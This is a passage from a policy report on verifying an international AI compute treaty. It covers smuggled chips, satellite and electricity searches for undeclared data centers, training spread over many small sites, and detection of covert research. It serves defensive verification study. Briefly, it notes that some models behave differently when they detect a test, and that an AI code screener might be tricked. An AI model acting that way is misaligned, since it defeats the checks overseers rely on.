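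### Chips sold before an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once all new chips go from the factory into monitored sites, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But that search would have to cover every chip already sold. Sellers had no treaty duty to record where those chips went, and even a good sales record names only the first owner. Some buyers have since resold their chips, merged with other companies or gone out of business.

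A long delay between negotiation and entry into force makes this worse, because each government can see what it will soon have to declare. North Korea joined the NPT about seven years before safeguards began there. A government that intended to cheat on an AI agreement could use the delay to stockpile chips outside any register without breaking any of the agreement's rules. Honest buyers might also rush to buy chips before restrictions began, so a rise in sales would be weak evidence of cheating.

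Chip-making countries could reduce the problem by requiring sellers to record a serial number, buyer and delivery address for every sale while the treaty is still being negotiated. Each year of such records would shrink the share of untraced chips, as long as production kept growing. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, as one scenario assumes, the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company today would be a little over 2 percent of the total instead of 22 percent. Those chips could still train the same models as before.

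### Leakage under US export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It forbids sales of the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell family, according to Tom's Hardware, and decides case by case on others, such as the H20 and H200. Smuggling that evades these rules is the best available evidence of how many chips can leave the recorded supply chain without anyone stopping them.

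Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. For the export side, it listed cases from indictments and news reports, which total about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). It then lowered this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it for undiscovered cases. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might sell, and added a share for chips that never pass through a dealer. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The table compares the results with two earlier estimates, from the Center for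 a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, export end, through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million | Reported cases, adjusted for false and undiscovered ones |
| Epoch AI, Chinese end, through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million | Number of dealers times sales per dealer |
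| Epoch AI, combined, through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Weighted blend of the two |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projection from the CNAS figure for 2024 |
| CNAS, 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Number of dealers times sales per dealer |

The estimates are only partly independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for its calculation at the Chinese end. Epoch AI also used some of the same news reports at both ends of its estimate. The agreement between the central figures therefore only modestly supports them.

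Much of the uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips comes from the share that investigators detect, which nobody has measured directly. Epoch AI uses a central assumption of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and two million at 10 percent.

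CNAS (2025) counts six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale chip smuggling, with totals from tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. It also found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training, so demand for foreign chips was strong. C4ADS could trace only small sums for some routes, such as $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy a few hundred H100s. Trade records that name the chip seem to capture only a small part of the trade.

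### The court cases and the missing 50,000

Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has established the amount in either. In the larger case, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on toward China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China between April and May 2025. Other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did, so Epoch AI assumed a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

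The other case is practically a small chip ledger. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Some of these may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI's range for how many reached China starts at zero. Comparing the importer's delivery records with a count at its sites revealed the gap but could not establish whether any chips had gone to China.

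Courts have established smaller quantities. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. They admitted exporting or trying to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025, with falsified shipping records. At about $31,000 per chip, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 believed, based on the plea deal, to have reached China. A verifier could easily overcount by treating every attempted shipment as successful.

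Another order, for 2,400 chips, was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI nevertheless counts those chips as diverted, which suggests a single visit after delivery is weak protection.

Investigators also tend to find undeclared chips late. US officials stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected company long before the indictment made the case public, and one arrest can reveal years of earlier sales. Finding the chips late still helps to correct a ledger, but a training run that used them may already be over.

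Leakage under an AI agreement could be lower than this. Export controls are one country's rules, and dealers who sell restricted chips inside China break no Chinese law. Under an agreement, China would itself have promised to register the chips. But a government that meant to cheat could use its own agencies to obtain chips secretly. Buckley and Barnes, in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*, cite officials who say that China's Ministry of State Security has set up a team to help companies acquire or smuggle chips.

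Some of the chips that are in China in violation of US law would probably be missing from even an honest government's register, because their owners may fear losing them or exposing a supplier. These chips may also distort the existing figures. Epoch AI estimates that China bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million that Epoch's ownership data attribute to China. If the two figures describe the same stock, the smuggled chips may be listed as belonging to companies outside China.

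### Location checks and the bills before Congress

A chip could help confirm its own location. It would use a secret key stored on it to answer a coded question from a server at a known place. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away along the cable. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but not to identify a building.

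This method requires no visit to the chip and reveals only its general location. The key must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. A chip without power does not respond, and the verifier then has to find out why. Older chips, which have the poorest records, may also lack suitable security features.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export. The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers abroad. US rules generally permit this, so Epoch AI leaves such rented computing power out of its smuggling estimate. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that three bills on chip exports to China were set to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. It is unclear whether the Chip Security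 Act was among them, and both chambers must agree on a final text before any of the three becomes law through the defense bill.

Such a law would serve US export policy, and its data would go to the US government or the manufacturer, so China would have little reason to trust the results. An international ledger would need a design that both sides had inspected, and rules on who may query a chip and how often.

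### How much a prepared government could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, sets out a policy the group recommends, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race toward AI far more capable than people. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates how much computing power China could divert, starting one year before the deal, without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal.

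The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out the plan's chip policies competently. Under those policies, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarizes them, chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The essay answers critics who called this a global panopticon by comparing it with US rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and keep records without making the pills expensive. The comparison is fair on the burden to business but is weaker evidence of accuracy, since some of those medicines still reach the illegal market.

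In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. In discussions after publication, readers and members of the group used a central estimate of 1.5 million, while one branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. These figures are for what China could divert by the start of the deal and do not account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

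In its suggestions for further research, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Smuggling figures are another reason for caution. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 2 percent of the world's stock and more than the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because much of the smuggling left evidence and the plan's controls would be far stricter. Still, a reader who doubts that governments would apply those controls well should expect a figure higher than 1.4 percent.

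Members of the AI Futures Project think a hidden stock of this size would be tolerable because the declared projects would have so much more. About half of the 200 million would go to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth as much computing power and should progress slowly. Some readers objected that a much more efficient training method could make 500,000 chips enough. The plan requires companies to publish their AI research, so the covert project would learn of the method immediately. The group accepts that ideas will spread, so it proposes restricting dangerous advances in methods and letting progress come mainly from additional chips, which a covert project cannot copy from a published paper.

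Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the additional chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of methods, and thinks this would be easier to enforce. But hidden chips would then matter more, since a covert stock of 500,000 is 0.25 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents but 2.5 percent of 20 million. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which stops all large training runs, a project with 500,000 hidden chips would have no lawful rival.

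## Searching for undeclared data centers

A chip that has dropped out of every sales record still needs a building with electricity and cooling, so a verifier can search for the buildings. The search can start without anyone's permission because satellites pass over every country. How well it works depends mostly on the size of the site. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to miss unless someone has disguised it, while one with 1,000 can look like a hospital or a supermarket from outside.

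### What shows from outside

Optical satellites photograph the ground in sunlight. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, enough to notice cleared land and new roofs. The sharpest commercial images have a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer. Neither kind of image shows the chips inside a building, so analysts look for the equipment outside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. These features vary by country, and Chinese substations, for instance, are often inside a plain rectangular building.

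Infrared satellites measure heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. But many thermal images are coarse. One pixel from the Landsat-8 satellite covers 100 by 100 meters, about five times the area of a building that could hold 10,000 H100s. The British company SatVu launched a satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images show when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. That is a sales claim to investors about sites they already know of, and finding an unknown site is harder.

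Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimeters across, but the photographs still show only its exterior. Aircraft also need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a data center can refuse.

Electricity records can reveal a data center in a building that looks ordinary. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while a data center's use is high and nearly constant. The verifier needs the power company's cooperation to get these records. They also miss any site that generates its own power, as some lawful data centers do.

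### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten examined which of these signs remain at four site sizes. The last column below adds the time each site would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

| Site in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | Detectable if nobody hides it | Detectable if someone does | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
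| 100,000 | 100 to 200 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Yes | Hard to conceal, but a hidden site cannot be ruled out | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Mostly | A hidden site cannot be ruled out | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Rarely | No | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | No | 10 months |

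Cooling is the most important feature to look for when searching for undeclared data centers. Chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but give off 10 megawatts of heat, and the equipment needed to remove that much heat is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Three percent of several million buildings is still a large number, so a tower alone is weak evidence of a data center. A row of tall towers beside a modestly sized building is the distinguishing sign.

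Designers use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, for data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Central chillers of some kind serve 3 percent of American commercial buildings and 19 percent of commercial floor space. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits entirely in a 12-meter container and uses the same type of air-conditioning units as 43 percent of commercial buildings.

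Smaller data centers are also harder to identify by their electricity use. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have such loads too. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A load of one megawatt could come from a cold store or a large hotel. A site that draws 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized customers.

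Power per chip may be higher than Koopmanschap and Barten assume. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including servers and network switches, and perhaps 200 with newer chips. Higher power use would make each site slightly easier to notice, but not enough to move it to another row of the table.

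Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that deliberate concealment is the least certain part of their analysis, because their only upper limit on the size of a hidden site comes from the roughly one million untraced chips.

### The one study behind the 10,000-chip limit

The claim that satellites can find sites of 10,000 chips rests on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's 2025 *Data Center Classifier*, a tool for recognizing data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

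These results give only a rough detection limit. If the largest site the classifier missed had 3.2 megawatts and it found every site above 10, the true limit could lie anywhere between the two. Four misses are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect small sites, since one that recognized half of them would still miss four out of four about 6 percent of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which matters just as much. A program that labeled every large building a data center would also find all the large data centers, but would be useless for a search. They note that one study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 chips, but not that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may do better than anything in the open literature.

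Satellite detection also depends on a site's power and heat, and each megawatt supports more computation as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated September 2026) estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier with the same satellites could miss more than twice as much computing power.

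### What the imagery surveys could establish

Two groups have used commercial images to study real data centers, none of whose operators were trying to hide them from a treaty. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites, which together had 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the database contained 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage has clearly grown since the earlier figure of 15 percent, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, although that figure was based on a slightly different way of counting chips.

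Most of these discoveries began with a tip. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that optical images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. This is less optimistic than the classifier's perfect score above 10 megawatts, but the two are compatible because recognizing a data center in a picture of one is easier than searching a country for it.

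Once analysts know where a site is, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI does this by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. At one building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

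The method can also produce large errors. Its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building, because the analysts had mistaken another type of cooler for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center is an exception to the rule that large sites have visible cooling equipment. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

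Permits provide some of the missing information. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application states the number of generators and how much power each can supply, and it may include blueprints. Permits are less useful for verifying a treaty, because many governments do not publish them and a covert project would be unlikely to file an accurate application. They help most when an inspector can compare them with an image of the site.

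The Federation of American Scientists describes a case of this kind at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The company received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 the following spring. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

Its other case was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundation still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A verifier could check a party's declared construction dates against images in the same way.

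Neither survey showed which chips were inside the data centers or what the chips were doing. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner's known purchases, which would not work for a hidden site with an unknown owner. Even at Omaha, where it knows the owner, it marks the user as "speculative".

### A month of work at a site that is hard to find

Consider a site with 1,000 H100s that nobody has declared. It draws about one megawatt, less than a third as much as the largest data center that Clymer's classifier missed. At 40 percent utilization, it performs:

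1,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The site would take one month to reach the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. That limit is the strictest of its kind in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The treaty's separate limit on further training of an existing model is a tenth as high, and the site would pass it in three days. If the chips use the faster 8-bit format, which Epoch AI believes most developers of leading models now use, the site would reach the first limit in about 15 days.

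This leaves little time for a search. Even if a satellite photographed the building every week and an analyst found the first picture suspicious, the operator could finish the run before the parties agreed on a visit. The verifier would have a better chance of noticing the site during construction, but installing 1,000 chips in an existing building may not require much construction.

The same site matters much less at higher limits. It would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the thresholds for a ban in the other proposals. Satellites that can find a site with 10,000 chips would be good enough for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since a site just below that size would need about eight years to reach the threshold. A government that wants a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP has to rely mainly on other evidence, because the smallest sites that satellites can find are roughly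 ten times the size that matters for that ban.

### How many innocent buildings would need a visit

A more sensitive search finds more small sites, but it also flags more innocent ones. Suppose a verifier screens the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts for undeclared AI work and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 sites

30,000 × 0.01 = 300 sites

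At New START's pace of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need 5.5 to 17 years to visit all the flagged sites. If there were one real violator and the screening had an 80 percent chance of flagging it, the chance that any particular flagged site was the violator would be below 1 percent. The hosts would also know the odds were this low, and they would probably start to object after the first fifty fruitless visits.

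A 1 percent false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can tell AI data centers from other data centers, or always tell data centers from other industrial buildings. If the screening wrongly flagged 20 percent of ordinary data centers, the list would grow to between 2,000 and 6,000. The estimate also includes only buildings already known to be data centers, but a hidden one might look like another kind of building. Every million other buildings screened at the same 1 percent rate would add 10,000 false alarms.

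Searching only for large sites is much more manageable. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers exceed 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. For that many sites, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would lead to between three and 13 visits, well within a year's quota.

For smaller sites, the verifier can require two independent signs of an undeclared data center before it sends inspectors. For example, an ordinary electricity bill could clear a building that looks suspicious in an image. If the second check also had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, both checks would wrongly flag only one to three of the data centers. But if each check caught the violator 80 percent of the time, both together would catch it only 64 percent of the time. The electricity check would never flag a site with its own generators.

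Sensors near a suspected building could help narrow the list of possible sites further. They can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, and existing methods can detect underground construction. Because the sensors have to be close to the site, they are only useful for checking places that are already under suspicion.

### A reactor that satellites saw but did not identify

Around 2001, Syria began constructing a building near Dair Alzour, in the desert by the Euphrates. It was a square a little under 50 meters on each side, about the footprint of a data center for 10,000 H100s. Outer walls and a roof hid the outline of what was inside. American officials later said their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In spring 2007 the United States obtained photographs taken inside it, which showed parts of a nuclear reactor. Israeli aircraft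 destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up a new building there. It said the old one had been a military installation with no nuclear purpose. IAEA inspectors made their only visit to the site in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. The pumping station on the river also had enough capacity to cool a reactor. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. In 2025 it reported finding more uranium particles at one of three other sites suspected of links to the reactor.

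Satellites photographed the building at Dair Alzour for years, but analysts could not interpret the images correctly until a human source helped them. Once they knew what to look for, they could use old images to trace the construction back to its start. A verifier of an AI agreement should therefore keep an archive of images from before the agreement took effect, including images of buildings that seem unimportant.

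An abandoned data center would leave weaker evidence than an abandoned nuclear site, because computation leaves no particles in the soil and the owner could truck the chips away. An oversized substation, heavy cables and foundations for cooling units might remain, along with any electricity records. Inspectors could use these to show that the building had housed a large amount of computing equipment, but probably not which model had been trained there.

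In their study of seabed data centers, Teague and colleagues also found that the best time to look is during construction. A seabed site would be difficult to detect once running, and thermal satellites would miss it in most coastal waters. But few shipyards can build one and few ships can install it, and both the shipyards and the ships are visible from space. Later repairs would also attract attention. They consider the seabed a much less likely hiding place than an ordinary industrial building on land, where deliveries and technicians' visits look normal.

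### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally keep the chips for a training run together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If a developer can divide a 10,000-chip run among buildings with 1,000 chips each, no building is large enough for satellites to find reliably.

How much this costs depends on the connections between the buildings. Take a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, each stored in two bytes. After every training step, each site has to share its proposed changes with the others, which comes to about 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats links above 25 gigabits per second as fast. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this is slower than the links between AI chips but faster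 than almost any internet connection outside a data center. At that speed, one exchange takes:

1,600 gigabits ÷ 25 gigabits per second = 64 seconds

The calculation itself is much faster. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a step with four million tokens needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ten sites together could do that in about 0.6 seconds. The chips would be waiting for data 99 percent of the time, so a run that would otherwise take three days would take most of a year.

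Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that Google DeepMind found a way to train models across separate data centers with 100 times less bandwidth. In the example, the exchange would then take 0.64 seconds instead of 64, so even if the chips stopped work during every exchange, they would be busy about half the time. Alternatively, a link of 0.25 gigabits per second, which many ordinary offices have, would now do what previously needed 25. A rule that relies on the 25-gigabit limit to keep small clusters from working together therefore becomes weaker as these methods improve. However, savings from a research experiment may not carry over fully to a large run across sites with different equipment.

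Chips spread over many buildings are also harder to coordinate. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 10,000 chips have about five hardware failures a day. Each failure either delays the other buildings or requires software that can continue without the affected one. Every building also needs its own power supply, spare parts and technicians.

More sites also give the verifier more chances. If each of ten sites has a 10 percent chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, the probability that the verifier finds at least one is:

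1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent

To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months, a developer would need 100,000 H100s, which it could split across a hundred sites of 1,000 each. Even if the verifier had only a 3 percent chance of finding each site, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and the network links and staff there might lead to others. Distributed training is therefore much more useful for evading a low limit than a high one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would not need to distribute training because a single site would be enough.

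Baker and colleagues expect both whistleblower programs and chip tracking to remain effective when a project is split among small clusters. A project with a hundred sites depends on many more people keeping quiet than a project with one.

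## Detecting undeclared research and the people who do it

A better way of training AI can matter as much as a hidden data center, but it may begin with a few researchers and one server, while the data center needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If secret research kept up that pace for five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹. Sixteen undeclared H100s could then train it in about a week instead of five years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs, so a verifier would have to look for researchers as well as machines.

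### How few chips an idea needs

Barnett studied 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the computation in the inventors' published experiments for each innovation and noted the hardware they used. About half of the innovations could still have been developed under a rule limiting every researcher to eight H100s, or one standard server. Nine took hardly any computation to develop because they only made an existing calculation run faster, which their inventors could test without training a whole model.

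The experiments on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 at 40 percent utilization could repeat them all in about 28 hours.

A laboratory with eight H100s would not have to declare them, because the draft treaty's limit is 16. It would draw about 8 kilowatts, no more than a few household ovens, which is too little for a satellite to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports knowing of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

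Barnett's figures probably understate how much computation researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But a team short of chips might manage with less. Among innovations that took significant computation, the total computation used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware needed about doubled each year. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A site of that size would still be hard to see from above, but a chip ledger would be much more likely to reveal it than to reveal a single server.

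### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for verifiers. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Including other improvements from the literature, the total gain at small scale was still below a factor of 100.

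Most of the rest seems to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and from a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run. By their reconstruction, methods had become 3,360 times more efficient at the computing levels of 2023, and these two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

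This extrapolates from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. If it holds, a covert team with one server would gain much less from its discoveries than the yearly threefold improvement suggests. To get the full benefit, the team would need a large training run, which requires chips, electricity and suppliers that a verifier can look for. Scher adds that people in the industry say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The team would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

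However, the Transformer appears in both studies. It brought the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the gain grew with scale, yet its inventors needed only eight chips to develop it. A small covert team could make a similar discovery unnoticed and leave the large run until later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their computing power kept growing. A team with few chips would look for methods that work with few chips, so past results may be a poor guide to what it would find.

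A verifier can also check declared data centers for the results of secret research. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs there for methods that nobody has declared or published. A covert team that wanted to use a large declared cluster would have to expose its new method to inspectors. The review would not reveal a method that the team used only on its own hidden chips.

### Scher's four groups of mechanisms

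Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research and groups them by target into four categories. He ranks them by informally judging their costs and benefits. Five of the 28, including all three for non-proliferation, are not verification in the usual sense but would still make other parties more confident.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
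|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone must talk, or leave a trace that others can find |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, registered research plans, signed staff statements, automated code review | They cover only organizations that the verifier knows |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI systems are asked to do | They miss undeclared chips |
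| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and secret methods, from spreading | They delay a covert project but cannot show that none exists |

A high-risk organization is one whose lawful work or expertise is close to the banned research. Under the draft treaty, a company such as OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but would have to stop developing better ones. Its staff would still know how to develop them, and to an outsider, a team improving a product could look much like one improving a model.

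**Registered research plans.** Researchers would file their plans with the verifier before starting work. Scher expects this mainly to prevent honest mistakes. It would also change what the verifier has to prove, much as a duty to declare data centers does. If inspectors find an unregistered experiment, the company can't claim that it misunderstood the limits. A reviewer may still approve a harmful plan, because the results of research are hard to predict.

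**Resident auditors** would be the verifier's own staff, working full time inside selected companies. Scher and colleagues propose auditors from the United States and China. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike those inspectors, who watch a plant whose purpose doesn't change, AI auditors would have to judge thousands of code changes. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI system screen the code and report only possible violations, although inspectors would need assurance that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

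**Signed staff statements.** Several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, would regularly sign a statement that their organization is neither doing nor planning banned research. US law similarly requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify company accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Staff statements are cheap to collect, and a company that lies has to find several people willing to sign. Scher concedes that the method would not work against a highly competent adversary, which could choose signatories who were loyal or knew nothing about the research.

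The verifier could also test each company's new models. If a model improved although the company had declared no new methods and no extra computation, the verifier could ask the company to explain the improvement. It could not treat the improvement as proof of undeclared research, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

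### Giving a witness a safe way to report

The mechanisms for declared organizations do little to detect a project in an unknown building. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm a report independently.

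The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. It would cancel any secrecy clause that forbade such reports, and parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. These protections are strongest for people who can already leave their country, because a government running a secret project would itself be responsible for preventing retaliation against anyone who revealed it.

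Baker and colleagues also point out that encrypted messages do not protect someone whose computer or office is under surveillance. They propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who was a witness.

Witnesses may not know that they have seen a violation, because an engineer who worked on a training run, for example, may not know what the government declared about it. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a screen that neither side's representatives can see. The engineer could then report a false entry without handing over any code.

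### What it would mean to declare people

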